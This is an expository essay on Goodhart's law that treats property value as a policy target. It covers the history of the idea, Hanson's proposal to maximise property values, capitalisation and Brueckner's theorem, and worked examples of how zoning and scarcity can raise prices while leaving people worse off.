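# Property value as a target: how optimising a measured quantity departs from its goal, and how to limit the damage

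## Measured targets, and why property value is chosen as one

A measured target is a number that people try to raise because it stands in for something they want but cannot observe directly. Schools use test scores this way, and central banks have used the growth of the money supply. The number and the goal usually move together at first, which is why people choose the number, but they can diverge once enough effort goes into raising it. Property value, the price of land and buildings together, is a good example for studying how this happens because most people have a rough sense of it, governments already collect it for tax purposes, and at least one economist has proposed that cities should choose their policies by it.

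### Goal, proxy and target

Suppose the council of a town with 1,000 homes has the goal of making its residents better off. It can't measure this directly, so it tracks the average price at which homes sell. The average price is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the council uses in place of the goal. If the council then promises the town manager a bonus for every percentage point the average rises, the proxy becomes a target, meaning a proxy to which somebody has tied decisions, rewards or training.

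A manager pursuing the bonus puts light optimisation pressure on the measure by choosing between two park plans according to their likely effect on prices. The manager puts heavy pressure on it by searching every zoning rule, permit and tax provision in town for anything that moves the average. Sooner or later, that search will show that refusing permits for small flats keeps cheap sales out of the average. The average then rises although no household has gained, and the people who would have bought the flats have lost. A rise in the proxy while the goal stalls or falls is called divergence.

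Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, put much the same vocabulary into mathematical form. The goal is a function G that gives each possible state s of a system (here, the town) a number for how good it is, and the proxy is another function, M. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, does not know G well enough to act on it, so the regulator picks a threshold c and accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c. Raising c is one way to optimise harder. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse, and they describe four mechanisms that can cause this. Such a collapse does not always mean divergence, because M can stop carrying information about G without G falling.

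### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

The name in that definition comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s. In 1971 the Bank gave up its ceilings on bank lending, and the banks gave up the cartel that had fixed their interest rates. The authorities meant to manage credit through market interest rates instead. They had some reason for confidence, because the Bank's equations linking the stock of money to incomes, prices and interest rates had fitted the 1960s fairly well.

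These equations fitted the next few years badly. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche estimated one on data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used it to predict the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of them. In eight, the prediction was off by more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance only about one time in twenty. For M1, a narrower measure, only two predictions were off by that much.

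Goodhart recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) that the banks competed for business by raising the rates they paid on deposits while holding down their lending rates. At times the deposit rate was higher than the lending rate, so a firm could borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another and keep the difference. Each such loan increased M3 but not spending. The Bank made the problem worse when it called in "special deposits" to reduce the banks' funds, because this narrowed the gap between the two rates still further. Over six months of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent.

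This was the background to a remark Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Several countries had chosen a monetary aggregate to steer by, and the relationships seemed to have broken down most severely for the chosen aggregates. Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. That caution seems right, because the British episode does not isolate the effect of steering by M3. The reform that changed how the authorities managed money also changed how banks set their rates, and Hacche gave most weight to that structural change. Goodhart also points out, though later retellings tend to omit it, that the authorities who set a target want to show they have met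 it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figure that they see others carrying out.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea from social statistics, arguably before Goodhart, according to Manheim and Garrabrant. They quote him as saying that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where police were under pressure to raise it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made the courts' decisions less just. Campbell took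 such cases seriously but admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin a year later in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, and reworded the claim as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was discussing examination results at that point, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers. People had begun stating the law more strongly well before either paper. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) credited Goodhart with teaching that a statistic gives false readings "at once" when somebody uses it for control.

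The three claims differ in strength, and Goodhart's is the narrowest. It concerns a correlation, allows exceptions, and does not imply that anyone ends up worse off. For example, M3 could remain an accurate measure of deposits while becoming a poor guide to spending. Campbell's claim is that heavier use of a measure corrupts it more, and also harms what people wanted to monitor. Strathern's sentence has no degrees and no qualifier such as "tend to". Taken literally, it would make any measure useless as soon as someone adopts it as a target.

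The claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is false if taken literally, and Davies gives two counterexamples in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat uses room temperature as both measure and target, and the temperature remains a good measure. Someone who wants to eliminate smallpox can count infections, and the count will remain a good guide to progress. In both cases the target is the goal itself. Davies reads Goodhart as warning more specifically about policy that works through a proxy for something nobody can observe directly. He advises targeting what you care about, even where a related quantity would be easier to measure.

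The thermostat example does not carry over to property value, because house prices are only related to the goal, unless the goal is simply to make owners richer. Goodhart's claim therefore gives a reason to expect that a correlation between prices and residents' welfare, observed when nobody was targeting prices, will weaken once a city targets them. If Campbell was right, the damage should grow with the amount of money and the number of careers that depend on the figure. Neither claim implies that property value becomes useless as a measure as soon as a council adopts it as a target, and how fast it degrades is an empirical question.

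### Markets, rules and trained systems

Who or what does the optimising also matters. In a market, the pressure comes from many people who act on prices, mostly without thinking about the town as a whole. A family that hears good things about a school bids more for a house nearby, and a builder who sees the higher price puts up flats on the next plot. Neither is trying to raise the town's property value. Anyone who spots a cheap way to make a property look more valuable can also profit from it at once.

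Pressure from a rule that officials apply builds up more slowly. Suppose a transport ministry pays for a railway line whenever the expected rise in nearby land values exceeds the cost. Its officials search little, comparing only a handful of routes a year. Developers and consultants probably search harder, learning which forecasts win approval and writing their applications to match. M3 in the early 1970s was a mixture of these two cases, because officials watched the aggregate while firms that didn't care about it moved it by profiting from the gap between two interest rates.

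With an AI system, engineers choose a score and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise the score. The procedure can try far more variations than a planning office could. It also does not compare the results with the goal unless the engineers build that in, whereas a planner may object to a plainly absurd plan. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider the problem especially critical for AI.

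### What "property value" can mean

Four different quantities go by this name, and none of them is easy to observe.

The sale price is the only measure of property value that comes directly from a transaction, and it exists only for properties that sell. If 50 of the town's 1,000 homes sell in a year, the other 950 have no current sale price. The 50 are also not a fair sample. If more of the sales than usual are starter flats, the average price will fall even if every home in town has held its value. The price also covers everything the buyer gets, so it doesn't separate the value added by a new kitchen from the value added by a better bus service.

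An assessed value is an official estimate, usually made for the property tax. It is useful because it covers homes that have not sold. But the assessor infers it from other sales, it may be several years old, and in some places the law limits how fast it can rise. Owners also have a reason to argue for a lower estimate, since it can reduce their tax bill. If a city uses assessed values as a target, its results will depend partly on the assessor's methods, which can change even when nothing in the town has.

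Land value is the price of a site without its buildings. It is an attractive measure for judging public works because a new park improves the location, not the buildings. But bare plots seldom sell in built-up areas. An assessor can subtract an estimate for the building from the price of the whole property, but any error in that estimate then causes an equal dollar error in the land value. Say a house sells for $400,000 and the assessor values the building at $250,000, which leaves $150,000 for the land. If the building is really worth $275,000, the land is worth $125,000, so an error of about 9 per cent on the building has caused an error of 20 per cent on the land.

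A city's total property value covers every property, most of which did not sell that year, so it consists largely of estimates. It also either includes or leaves out schools and parks, which never come to market. A total and an average can move in opposite directions. Suppose the town's 1,000 homes are worth $300,000 each, or $300 million in total, and a builder adds 200 flats worth $200,000 each without affecting existing prices. The total rises to $340 million, but the average falls to about $283,000. A council would therefore approve the flats if it were maximising the total and reject them if it were maximising the average.

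### Hanson's reason for using it

Despite these drawbacks, there is a case for running a city by property value. In *Max Local Property Values*, a note of a few paragraphs, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) proposed using total local property values as a proxy for the value of local government decisions. He reasoned that if governments do good things, people will want to move into the area and do business there. He didn't spell out the next step, which is that sites near a good school or on a safe street are limited, so the people who want them bid up the price. Hanson would have a betting market estimate future property values under each policy option, and the government would adopt the option with the highest estimate.

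Property value is an attractive target because it reflects how people weigh very different things against each other. A council choosing between a bypass and a swimming pool must compare noise, travel time, taxes and pleasure. House buyers make similar comparisons whenever they choose between two streets, and they have more reason to be careful than they would in a survey because they are spending their own money. Prices also reflect what buyers expect of schools and taxes over the years they plan to stay.

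Still, Hanson assumed the link between prices and good government and offered no evidence for it. His reasoning concerns people who want to move in, while a council's goal usually concerns the people who already live there, many of whom may rent. What newcomers will pay indicates residents' welfare only under certain conditions, such as people being able to move fairly freely. Hanson also didn't settle whether he meant total or average property value. The note begins with the total, but the market it describes estimates the average. On the figures above, the same block of flats would count as good by one measure and bad by the other.

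Whoever adopts such a target, or inherits one, has several jobs to do:

1. Test whether the measure fits the goal. This means naming the people who should end up better off, settling on one kind of property value, and finding out when that figure rises because those people have gained.
2. Search for ways to raise the figure to no good end, preferably before somebody with a bonus at stake finds them.
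3. Estimate how much pressure the measure can bear. A figure that is good enough for choosing between two parks may fail badly when somebody uses it to rewrite the whole zoning code.
4. Design the target itself: total or average, whose estimates to use, how much money should depend on the result, and which other limits should apply alongside it.
5. Keep checking once the target is in use, with at least one other measure of the same goal to which nobody has attached a reward.

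## When a higher property value means people are better off

Hanson assumed that good local government raises property values, and that a government which maximises them will therefore govern well. Economists had studied both claims for decades before he wrote. They had good evidence that buyers pay more to live where services are better or taxes are lower, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the policy that produces the highest property values is best for residents. The theorem that comes closest to proving this second claim assumes a method of maximising that no real council could follow.

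### From mobile households to house prices

The theory began as an answer to a problem about public goods, which the economist Paul Samuelson had defined as goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. To decide how much of such a good to provide, a government needs to know what it is worth to each person. But people who expect to be taxed according to the value they report have a reason to understate it and enjoy what others pay for. Samuelson and Richard Musgrave concluded that no market could determine the right amount, which left the decision to politics.

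Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this need not be true of services that towns provide. A family that wants good schools can move to a town that spends heavily on them, and a golfer can move to one with a municipal course. Their choice of town reveals what they want, much as a purchase in a shop does.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so jobs do not tie them to a place. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. Each town also has a population at which its services cost least per head, because residents share something the town has in a fixed amount. In Tiebout's example, if a town works best with 13,000 people and 500 yards of beach, a 600-yard beach cannot serve twice as many, and people who can't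 get in must choose the closest substitute elsewhere.

The model has no housing market, so nobody in it pays extra to live in the better town. Tiebout did remark in 1961 that people looking for good schools often find high rents and house prices, but, as Fischel notes, he offered no systematic evidence.

Adding houses to the model produces capitalisation, in which buyers build local benefits and taxes into property prices. For example, two identical houses stand on either side of a town boundary, and one town has a better school, worth $1,000 a year to the families looking for a house. At equal prices they would all choose the house with the better school, so they bid its rent up until it costs $1,000 a year more. If the advantage lasts forty years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it is worth about $17,200 today, and the price of the house rises by that much. If the better school also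 means $400 a year more in tax, the premium falls to about $10,300. The family that buys at this price is no better off than it would have been across the boundary, because the gain went to whoever owned the house when the school improved.

*The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values* (Oates, 1969) looked for this pattern in 53 residential municipalities in north-eastern New Jersey. Oates compared the median value of owner-occupied houses in each, allowing for distance from Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes. House values can also affect tax rates, because a town full of expensive houses can raise the same money with a lower rate. To account for this, he used two-stage least squares, which first predicts the tax rate and school spending from other variables and then relates the predictions to house values.

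Oates calculated that raising the tax rate from 2 to 3 per cent, with services unchanged, would take about $1,500 off the price of a typical $20,000 house. Full capitalisation would have taken off about $2,260, assuming a forty-year life and 5 per cent interest. An extra $200 a year for forty years is worth about $3,430, but the lower house price also reduces the tax bill. Buyers had therefore built roughly two-thirds of the tax increase into the price. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil added about $1,200, so a tax rise spent on schools would leave prices roughly unchanged. Oates warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude.

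Later work has confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. King (1977) found that a misspecified tax term had inflated the estimated extent of capitalisation by about 40 per cent. According to *New Evidence on Property Tax Capitalization* (Palmon and Smith, 1998), which describes a large literature, researchers mostly agree that higher expected taxes lower prices but disagree about how much. The property tax estimates collected in *The Economic Implications of House Price Capitalization* (Hilber, 2011) range from 67 to 145 per cent of full capitalisation, though a few studies found none. Evidence on schools has improved since researchers began comparing houses just either side of a catchment boundary, in much the same neighbourhood. One of the most demanding of these comparisons found that a one-standard-deviation rise in how much a school adds to its pupils' progress raises house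 prices by around 3 per cent.

### Capitalisation at the wrong level of spending

Oates took his result as support for Tiebout, who had concluded that competition between towns makes local services efficient. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar objected in 1974 that it was evidence against Tiebout. If people pay a premium for one town's mix of schools and taxes, somebody could profit by founding a second town with the same mix, and the premium would shrink as families moved there. In a full Tiebout equilibrium it would disappear. Thomas Nechyba, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007), concludes that both sides were partly right. Capitalisation shows that people do choose towns for their services, but it persists because something, chiefly the limited supply of land, stops the rest of Tiebout's process.

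A simpler reason why capitalisation cannot prove efficiency is that prices respond as the theory predicts even when there is too little or too much of a public good. Buyers will pay for a park that is far too small, and they will pay less for a house whose taxes support one that is far too big.

For example, suppose a town has 100 identical households, and each values a park of z hectares at $2,000 × √z a year, so the first hectare is worth much more than the fourth. Upkeep costs $100,000 a hectare, which the households share equally as tax. Assume that families can live equally well elsewhere, so competition for houses raises rents by the full value of the park. Assume also that tenants then deduct the tax from what they will pay the landlord.

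| Size of park (hectares) | Value to all households | Upkeep | Added rent, net of tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2.25 | $300,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |

Capitalisation is complete in every row, but only the one-hectare park is the right size. At that size, a little more park is worth $1,000 per hectare to each household, or $100,000 per hectare to all of them together, which is what it costs. This meets Samuelson's condition, under which a public good is at its efficient level when its users' marginal benefits add up to its marginal cost. The benefits are added because everyone uses the same hectare.

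Rents net of tax peak at the same park size, which makes property value appealing as a target. This result depends on deducting the tax, because a council that tried to maximise rents before tax would keep enlarging the park forever.

### Brueckner's theorem

The example assumes how rents respond. In *Property Value Maximization and Public Sector Efficiency*, a 1980 working paper published in 1983, the economist Jan Brueckner modelled the housing market that determines rents. His community is closed, meaning that nobody moves in or out, and its n residents together own all the land. They spend their income on housing and other goods, and they share a public good of size z that costs C(z). Builders make houses from land and materials. The government charges every house the same tax, C(z)/n, whatever its size.

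The most that a household can pay in rent while still reaching some level of well-being u is its income minus what it must spend on other goods to get there:

R = y − x(q, z, u)

Here y is income, including income from land, q is the size of the house, and x is the spending on other goods needed to stay at u. If the park grows slightly, x falls and R rises by the same amount. That amount is the marginal benefit of the park to the household, because it is what the household could give up and be no worse off.

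In a single-period model, total property value is the sum of these rents minus the tax, or ΣR − C(z). Brueckner's government chooses z to maximise this, treating land rent, the size of every house and the well-being of every resident as fixed. In its calculation, a larger park therefore only raises the sum of rents, by the residents' combined marginal benefit, and the tax, by the marginal cost. At the maximum these two increases are equal, which is Samuelson's condition.

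The flat tax also contributes. Because it does not rise with the size of the house, households pay the true cost of extra space and choose accordingly. The result is Pareto-efficient, which means that no rearrangement could make one resident better off without making another worse off. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still leave some residents very poor.

### Why a council cannot search for the peak

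Brueckner shows that it would be inefficient for a council to try several park sizes and keep the one with the highest property value. A real park affects land rent, house sizes and well-being, so the prices the council observes reflect changes that the theorem's government ignores.

Suppose nobody can enter or leave the town of 100 households, and the council enlarges the park from a quarter of a hectare to one hectare. Each household gets $1,000 more benefit a year and pays $750 more tax, so it is $250 better off. But every house comes with the same larger park, and no outsiders are bidding, so nobody has a reason to pay more than before for any house. In an appendix, Brueckner analyses households with tastes like these, where the value of the public good does not depend on house size or other spending. Land rent and house size then depend on the population and not on the public good. Total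 property value net of tax would therefore be the same for every size of park, so the council could not use it to tell which size is best.

If people had different tastes, prices would move, but they wouldn't necessarily rise when people became better off. For example, if people want smaller gardens when they have a good park, a larger park reduces the demand for land and lowers property values. A council seeking the highest property value would then keep the park too small.

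To follow the efficient version, the council would have to calculate what each household would pay if its well-being stayed the same. It would need to know every resident's utility function, which relates what a person consumes to how well off they are. A council that knew this could work out the right park directly. Brueckner concludes that property value maximisation is "not an operational method for achieving efficiency", and he rejects earlier writers' claim that it was a practical policy.

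Real prices come much closer to the theorem in one setting, a small town that people can freely enter and leave. The well-being of residents there depends on what they could get elsewhere, so the council's choices hardly change it. If the housing stock is also fixed for now, most of what Brueckner's government has to treat as constant actually is constant. Outsiders bid up rents whenever the park improves, so prices reflect its value, but tenants keep none of the gain because they pay it in higher rent.

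Brueckner used a model of this kind in 1979 to test whether towns spend too much. Property value first rises with spending and then falls, as in the park table, so a regression across many towns should show which side of the peak they are on, if they all err in the same direction. He found that towns with higher spending had lower property values, which suggested overspending. Deller and Maher (2005), in *Government, Effectiveness, Performance and Local Property Values*, applied a similar test to 1,830 municipalities in Wisconsin and concluded the opposite, that they were consistently providing too little. They recommended that local officials maximise property value, calling this "a clear decision rule".

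That recommendation goes further than the test supports. Deller and Maher acknowledge that a result of zero might mean that spending is right everywhere, that some towns overspend while others underspend, or that buyers ignore spending. A positive result is also open to doubt, because a municipality with more valuable property can afford more services. And a statewide average gives a council little guidance about its own budget.

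Two more of Brueckner's results limit the theorem, and both would matter even if a council knew everyone's tastes. He first replaces the flat tax with a property tax, which rises with the value of the house and is how American towns raise most of their money. If the tax equals 20 per cent of a home's annual value, a room that costs $1,000 a year to provide costs its occupant $1,200. Households that value the room at $1,100 go without it, although it is worth more to them than it costs to provide. The park still satisfies Samuelson's condition given the houses that exist, but the houses are the wrong size.

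The other result concerns who lives where. Brueckner imagines two groups with different tastes, each just large enough to fill one town of ideal size. The best arrangement gives each group its own town. If a few members of one group live in the other group's town, their own group's town has slightly too few people. That makes it a slightly worse place to live, so none of them would gain by moving there alone, though everyone in both towns would be better off if they all moved together. Yet each town provides the efficient amount of its public good for the mix of people it has, and neither council would see a problem in its own property values.

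### Whose tastes set the price

Empirical work on capitalisation usually relies on the open version of the model, in which people can move at no cost, have the same tastes and regard towns as interchangeable. Hilber doubts all three assumptions. Homeowners pay a lot to sell and move, and many people are attached to the place where they grew up, so a town can get somewhat worse without anyone leaving.

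Prices still reflect local services, because some people are moving anyway, and Fischel points out that a household that has already decided to move can ask about the schools with little extra effort. But prices then depend on the wishes of people who are moving, and more exactly on those of the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to pay the going price. Residents who value the town more than that buyer does, or value different things about it, don't affect the price unless they sell.

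The park example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose half of the 100 households value a park of z hectares at $3,000 × √z a year and the other half, who are long settled, value it at $1,000 × √z. The total is the same as before, so one hectare is still the right size. But suppose also that the families competing for houses all place the higher value on the park, and that the assessor values every home in town from the prices they pay. Measured property value now peaks at 2.25 hectares. Enlarging the park to that size raises the assessor's estimate of total rents net of tax from $200,000 to $225,000, while the residents' actual net benefit falls from $100,000 to $75,000. Each household that places the higher value on the park gains $250 a year, and each of the others loses $750.

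Something like this mismatch exists in American suburbs. Hilber cites his work with Christopher Mayer, which found that the median homebuyer outside central cities has school-aged children while the median voter does not. He therefore expects house prices to respond more to spending on schools than to spending on services for the elderly, except in retirement areas such as parts of Florida, where he expects the reverse. A council that set its budget to raise prices would move money from services for the elderly to schools whether or not its residents wanted that. Voters, however, may spend too little on schools. Samuelson's condition counts everyone who uses the service, so neither the marginal buyer nor the median voter is the right guide.

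Hilber's survey also covers spending that buys nothing useful, such as higher pay for the same work. Property value is a fairly good measure here. If local taxpayers bear the cost, buyers pay less for homes because they see a higher tax bill and no better service. If the money comes from a central government grant, wasting it doesn't change prices, so a council that looks only for falling prices will miss the waste.

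Different kinds of error can also cancel out. Hilber describes a town that spends too little on schools from the marginal buyer's point of view, so an extra dollar of grant money would raise property values by more than a dollar. If officials waste part of the grant, the increase may be exactly a dollar, which economists would otherwise take as a sign of efficiency. The price response also depends on how easily builders can add homes. Hilber concludes that the extent of capitalisation may contain little information about efficiency.

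### Who receives the rent

In Brueckner's model, residents own the land, so higher land rent comes back to them as income. In most towns, some of the rent goes to landlords who live elsewhere. *Maximization of equilibrium utility vs minimization of resources in the urban equilibrium* (Basso, Pezoa and Silva, 2024) examines this case in a standard model of a linear city with all its jobs at one end. Identical households choose how far from the jobs to live and how much land to occupy, trading a longer commute against cheaper land. The government takes a fraction μ of the land rent above what farmers would pay and divides it equally among residents.

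For any value of μ, the market outcome gives residents their level of well-being with the fewest possible resources, counting goods, commuting and farmland. Economists often define efficiency this way for cities. This definition treats a dollar as equally valuable whether a resident or an absentee landlord has it, and *Endogenous Parcel Contiguity and Rent Indeterminacy in a Finite-Household Monocentric City* (2026) still measures welfare this way. But the market outcome makes residents as well off as possible only if μ is 1, so that all of the excess rent returns to them.

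The gap arises because land costs residents more than it costs society. Suppose a site rents for p and a farmer would pay r for it. Using the site costs society r, the value of the lost crops. It costs the residents as a group r + (1 − μ)(p − r), where μ is the share of the excess rent p − r that the city captures, because some of the rent leaves town. If a site rents for $10,000 a year, a farmer would pay $2,000, and the city captures a quarter of the excess, using the site costs society $2,000 a year and residents $8,000.

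Basso and colleagues find that the market city is then too short for its residents' good. A longer city would use more resources, but it would lower what people pay for housing and so shift money from landlords to residents. Property values would fall while residents gained, and a council with a property value target would reject the change. The model is simple, with identical households and a single centre, so it cannot show how large the conflict is in a real city. The conflict would still be hard to dismiss on those grounds, because Basso and colleagues describe the share of land rent that real governments capture as "way below 100%".

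### Conditions to check

Whoever chooses the target should be able to confirm most of the following conditions before treating a rise in property value as a gain for residents. The more of these conditions fail, the less a rise in prices should count without other evidence.

- The people whose welfare matters own the property, or receive most of the increase in rent through taxes or payments. Records of ownership and the share of tenants are the place to start. If outsiders own most of the homes, a price rise may be a cost to residents.
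- Recent buyers resemble the residents in age, income and whether they have children. Where they differ, the council needs separate evidence on services that buyers do not use.
- Buyers know about the service in question and care about it. A repaired sewer may add nothing to prices until the old one would have failed.
- The town is a small part of a wider housing market, and people can move into it. An improvement that reaches every town in the region gives nobody a reason to bid more for one of them.
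- The supply of homes changes little over the period of comparison. Otherwise part of the benefit may appear as extra homes at much the same price.
- The measured value is net of the full cost of the policy. Local taxes lower prices and so enter the figure, but a grant from taxpayers elsewhere does not, and its cost has to go in separately.
- The policy has little effect on neighbouring towns. Sending lorries through the next town may raise local prices and lower those next door by more.
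- The tax that pays for the policy does not do much to discourage building. A flat charge per house meets this condition better than a property tax, although it takes a larger share of a poor household's income.

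## Ways to raise property values that leave people worse off

Before a council ties a bonus to property value, it can search for harmful ways to raise the figure by writing down what goes into it and then looking for people and effects that it leaves out. Total property value adds up the prices of the homes inside the town boundary, and each price is roughly what the marginal buyer would pay. At least four things are missing from that sum, and each gives officials a way to raise it without making anyone's life better:

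- Homes that nobody built. The loss to the people who would have lived in them appears in no sale price. Officials can raise prices by keeping homes scarce.
- Buyers whom sellers, lenders or officials turned away. Prices depend only on people who are able to bid, and those people may pay extra to keep others out.
- Benefits that buyers do not notice or do not much want. Officials can move money away from these and towards things that buyers will pay for.
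- Effects outside the boundary. Officials can send floodwater to the next town.

Some of these actions can also do good. Refusing a permit may prevent a nuisance, and a flood wall may protect more than it harms. The council therefore needs a rough idea of how large each harm is, not just a list of harms.

### Keeping homes scarce

Suppose everyone who would like to live in a town stands in a line, ordered by how much they would pay, highest first. The nth person would pay up to $30,000 − $100n a year for a home, and a home costs $10,000 a year to provide. If the town has N homes, the first N people live in them. They all pay the same rent, $30,000 − $100N, which is the most the Nth person would pay.

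Net property value is the total rent minus the cost of providing the homes, or N × ($20,000 − $100N) a year. The total benefit is the most that all the residents together would pay minus the same cost, or about $20,000N − $50N² a year. It is larger than net property value because most residents would have paid more than they do.

| Homes | Rent per home | Net property value | Residents' gain after paying rent | Total benefit |
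|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $25,000 | $0.75m | $0.125m | $0.875m |
| 100 | $20,000 | $1.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| 150 | $15,000 | $0.75m | $1.125m | $1.875m |
| 200 | $10,000 | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| 250 | $5,000 | −$1.25m | $3.125m | $1.875m |

Net property value peaks at $1.0 million with 100 homes, but total benefit peaks at 200 homes. A council that maximised net property value would build half as many homes as it should and lose $0.5 million of benefit a year.

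Adding one home to a town of 100 homes shows why. The new resident would pay $19,900 for a home that costs $10,000, a gain of $9,900. But the rent on each of the other 100 homes falls by $100, which moves $10,000 from owners to tenants. Net property value therefore falls by $100, even though the town as a whole gains $9,900. Brueckner's theorem avoids this error only because it assumes that the government treats rents as fixed in its calculation.

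If the council instead maximised total rent, without subtracting the cost of the homes, it would build 150. That is closer to the right number, but only because ignoring the cost is a second mistake that partly offsets the first. If it maximised average rent, it would build as few homes as possible.

Who loses depends on who owns the homes. Reducing the number of homes from 200 to 100 raises rents by $10,000 a year for each of the 100 households that remain, which moves $1.0 million a year from tenants to owners. The 100 households that no longer fit lose another $0.5 million, which nobody receives. If the remaining households own their homes, they pay the higher rent to themselves, so the whole loss falls on people outside the town, who have no vote in it.

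The example also depends on the town having few close substitutes. If there were twenty similar towns nearby and this one refused permits, people would live in one of the others rather than pay more to live here. Refusing permits raises prices when a large city does it, when many towns in a region do it at once, or when the town has something rare. *How the Gentry Won*, an article in the Texas Law Review, gives the example of a single owner of a long stretch of coastline, who can charge high prices by limiting access to it.

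Some limits on building can still be justified. Houses next to a slaughterhouse are worse places to live, so a rule that separates the two can make both owners and tenants better off. New homes can also bring noise and traffic. Suppose that this costs neighbours $2,000 a year for each new home in the example, and that the bids don't already reflect this cost. The right number of homes then falls from 200 to 180. A limit of 100 would require harm of $10,000 a year for each home, so a council that wants a limit that strict should be able to show harm of about that size.

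A property value target could even lead to more building in some places. *How the Gentry Won* notes that owners sometimes want restrictions so strong that they reduce the value of their own land, perhaps because they like the neighbourhood as it is. It also describes how a homeowner can block a developer from replacing a block of houses with a tall apartment building by holding out for all of the profit, even when the project would raise the total value of the land. If a town in the example had only 60 homes because its residents disliked change, maximising net property value would add 40 more, which would be better than the council's existing policy even though the target is wrong.

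### Whether voters and zoning really work this way

The economist William Fischel's homevoter hypothesis is an influential account of why towns restrict building. Most homeowners have most of their wealth in one house. They can't spread the risk by owning small parts of many houses, and no ordinary insurance policy pays out when a neighbourhood declines. They therefore vote in local elections with the value of their home in mind. Fischel saw a benefit in this, because it gives them a reason to care how well the town runs its schools, even when they have no children. But it also gives them a reason to oppose new building nearby.

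*How the Gentry Won* emphasises the role of risk in the homevoter argument, which holds that homeowners vote to protect the value of their homes. Consider a family with a $400,000 house and little else. A new apartment building might raise the house's value by $50,000 or lower it by $40,000, with equal probability. On average the family gains $5,000, so a council that maximised expected property value would approve the building. The family might well vote against it, because losing $40,000 could ruin its retirement plans. Homevoters therefore behave somewhat differently from a council with a property value target, though both have reason to favour scarcity when it reliably raises prices.

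Surveys make it harder to accept the simplest form of the hypothesis, that homeowners oppose new homes to keep prices up. Such owners should believe that new homes lower prices, but many voters believe the opposite. The Argument's *The anti-market delusion at the heart of the housing crisis* describes research in which most voters correctly predicted how supply affects used car prices, grain prices and plumbers' wages, but not housing prices. In a July 2025 Searchlight Institute poll, 44 per cent thought that more homes in their community would raise prices. These surveys cover voters in general, not only homeowners, and an owner might think that luxury flats raise prices while cheap ones next door lower them. Still, the surveys suggest that dislike of change or traffic explains part of the opposition.

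The restrictions could raise prices whatever voters intend. Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko tested this in *The Impact of Building Restrictions on Housing Affordability* (2003) by comparing house prices with construction costs. The two were close in much of the United States, but prices were far higher in places such as Manhattan and coastal California. Expensive land could explain this gap even without zoning, so they also compared two estimates of the price of land per square foot: the extra amount buyers paid for a slightly larger plot, and what was left of a house's price after subtracting construction costs. If land were simply scarce, the two estimates should be similar. In the expensive areas the second was often many times the first, which suggests that much of the price was for permission to have a house there.

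*How the Gentry Won* reports a broad academic consensus that land-use rules have become much stricter since the 1970s and have limited construction too much in many American metropolitan areas. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) challenged part of this consensus in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* by asking whether places with strict rules or difficult terrain respond differently when demand rises.

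The standard theory predicts that when incomes grow, prices will rise more and the housing stock will grow less in cities with tight building restrictions. Suppose that higher incomes would increase the demand for housing by 12 per cent if prices stayed the same, and that every 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by 1 per cent. If builders respond to each 1 per cent price rise with 2 per cent more homes, prices will rise by 4 per cent and the number of homes by 8 per cent. If restrictions limit that response to half a per cent more homes, prices will rise by 8 per cent and the number of homes by 4 per cent.

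Louie and colleagues found that in American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2020, faster income growth predicted the same growth in prices, homes and population whether or not the usual measures classed a city's housing supply as constrained. Their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares San Francisco with Houston. Real house prices grew by about 2.4 per cent a year in San Francisco and 1 per cent in Houston, while real income per person grew by 2.2 per cent and 0.83 per cent. Prices in both cities grew slightly faster than incomes, as they would if builders in the two places responded equally to demand. On this account, San Francisco is more expensive largely because its residents became richer and were willing to pay more for quality and location.

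Critics replied quickly. Salim Furth objected that the study measured demand by the growth of a city's total income, which depends on how many people live there. A city that blocks new homes keeps people out, so its total income grows more slowly, and the comparison may hide the effect it is meant to detect. Econlib's *Never reason from a population change* gives a similar warning in its title. Furth also thought some of the study's estimates showed prices growing faster in constrained cities, and that the study should have focused on very large cities. Michael Wiebe published a separate critique.

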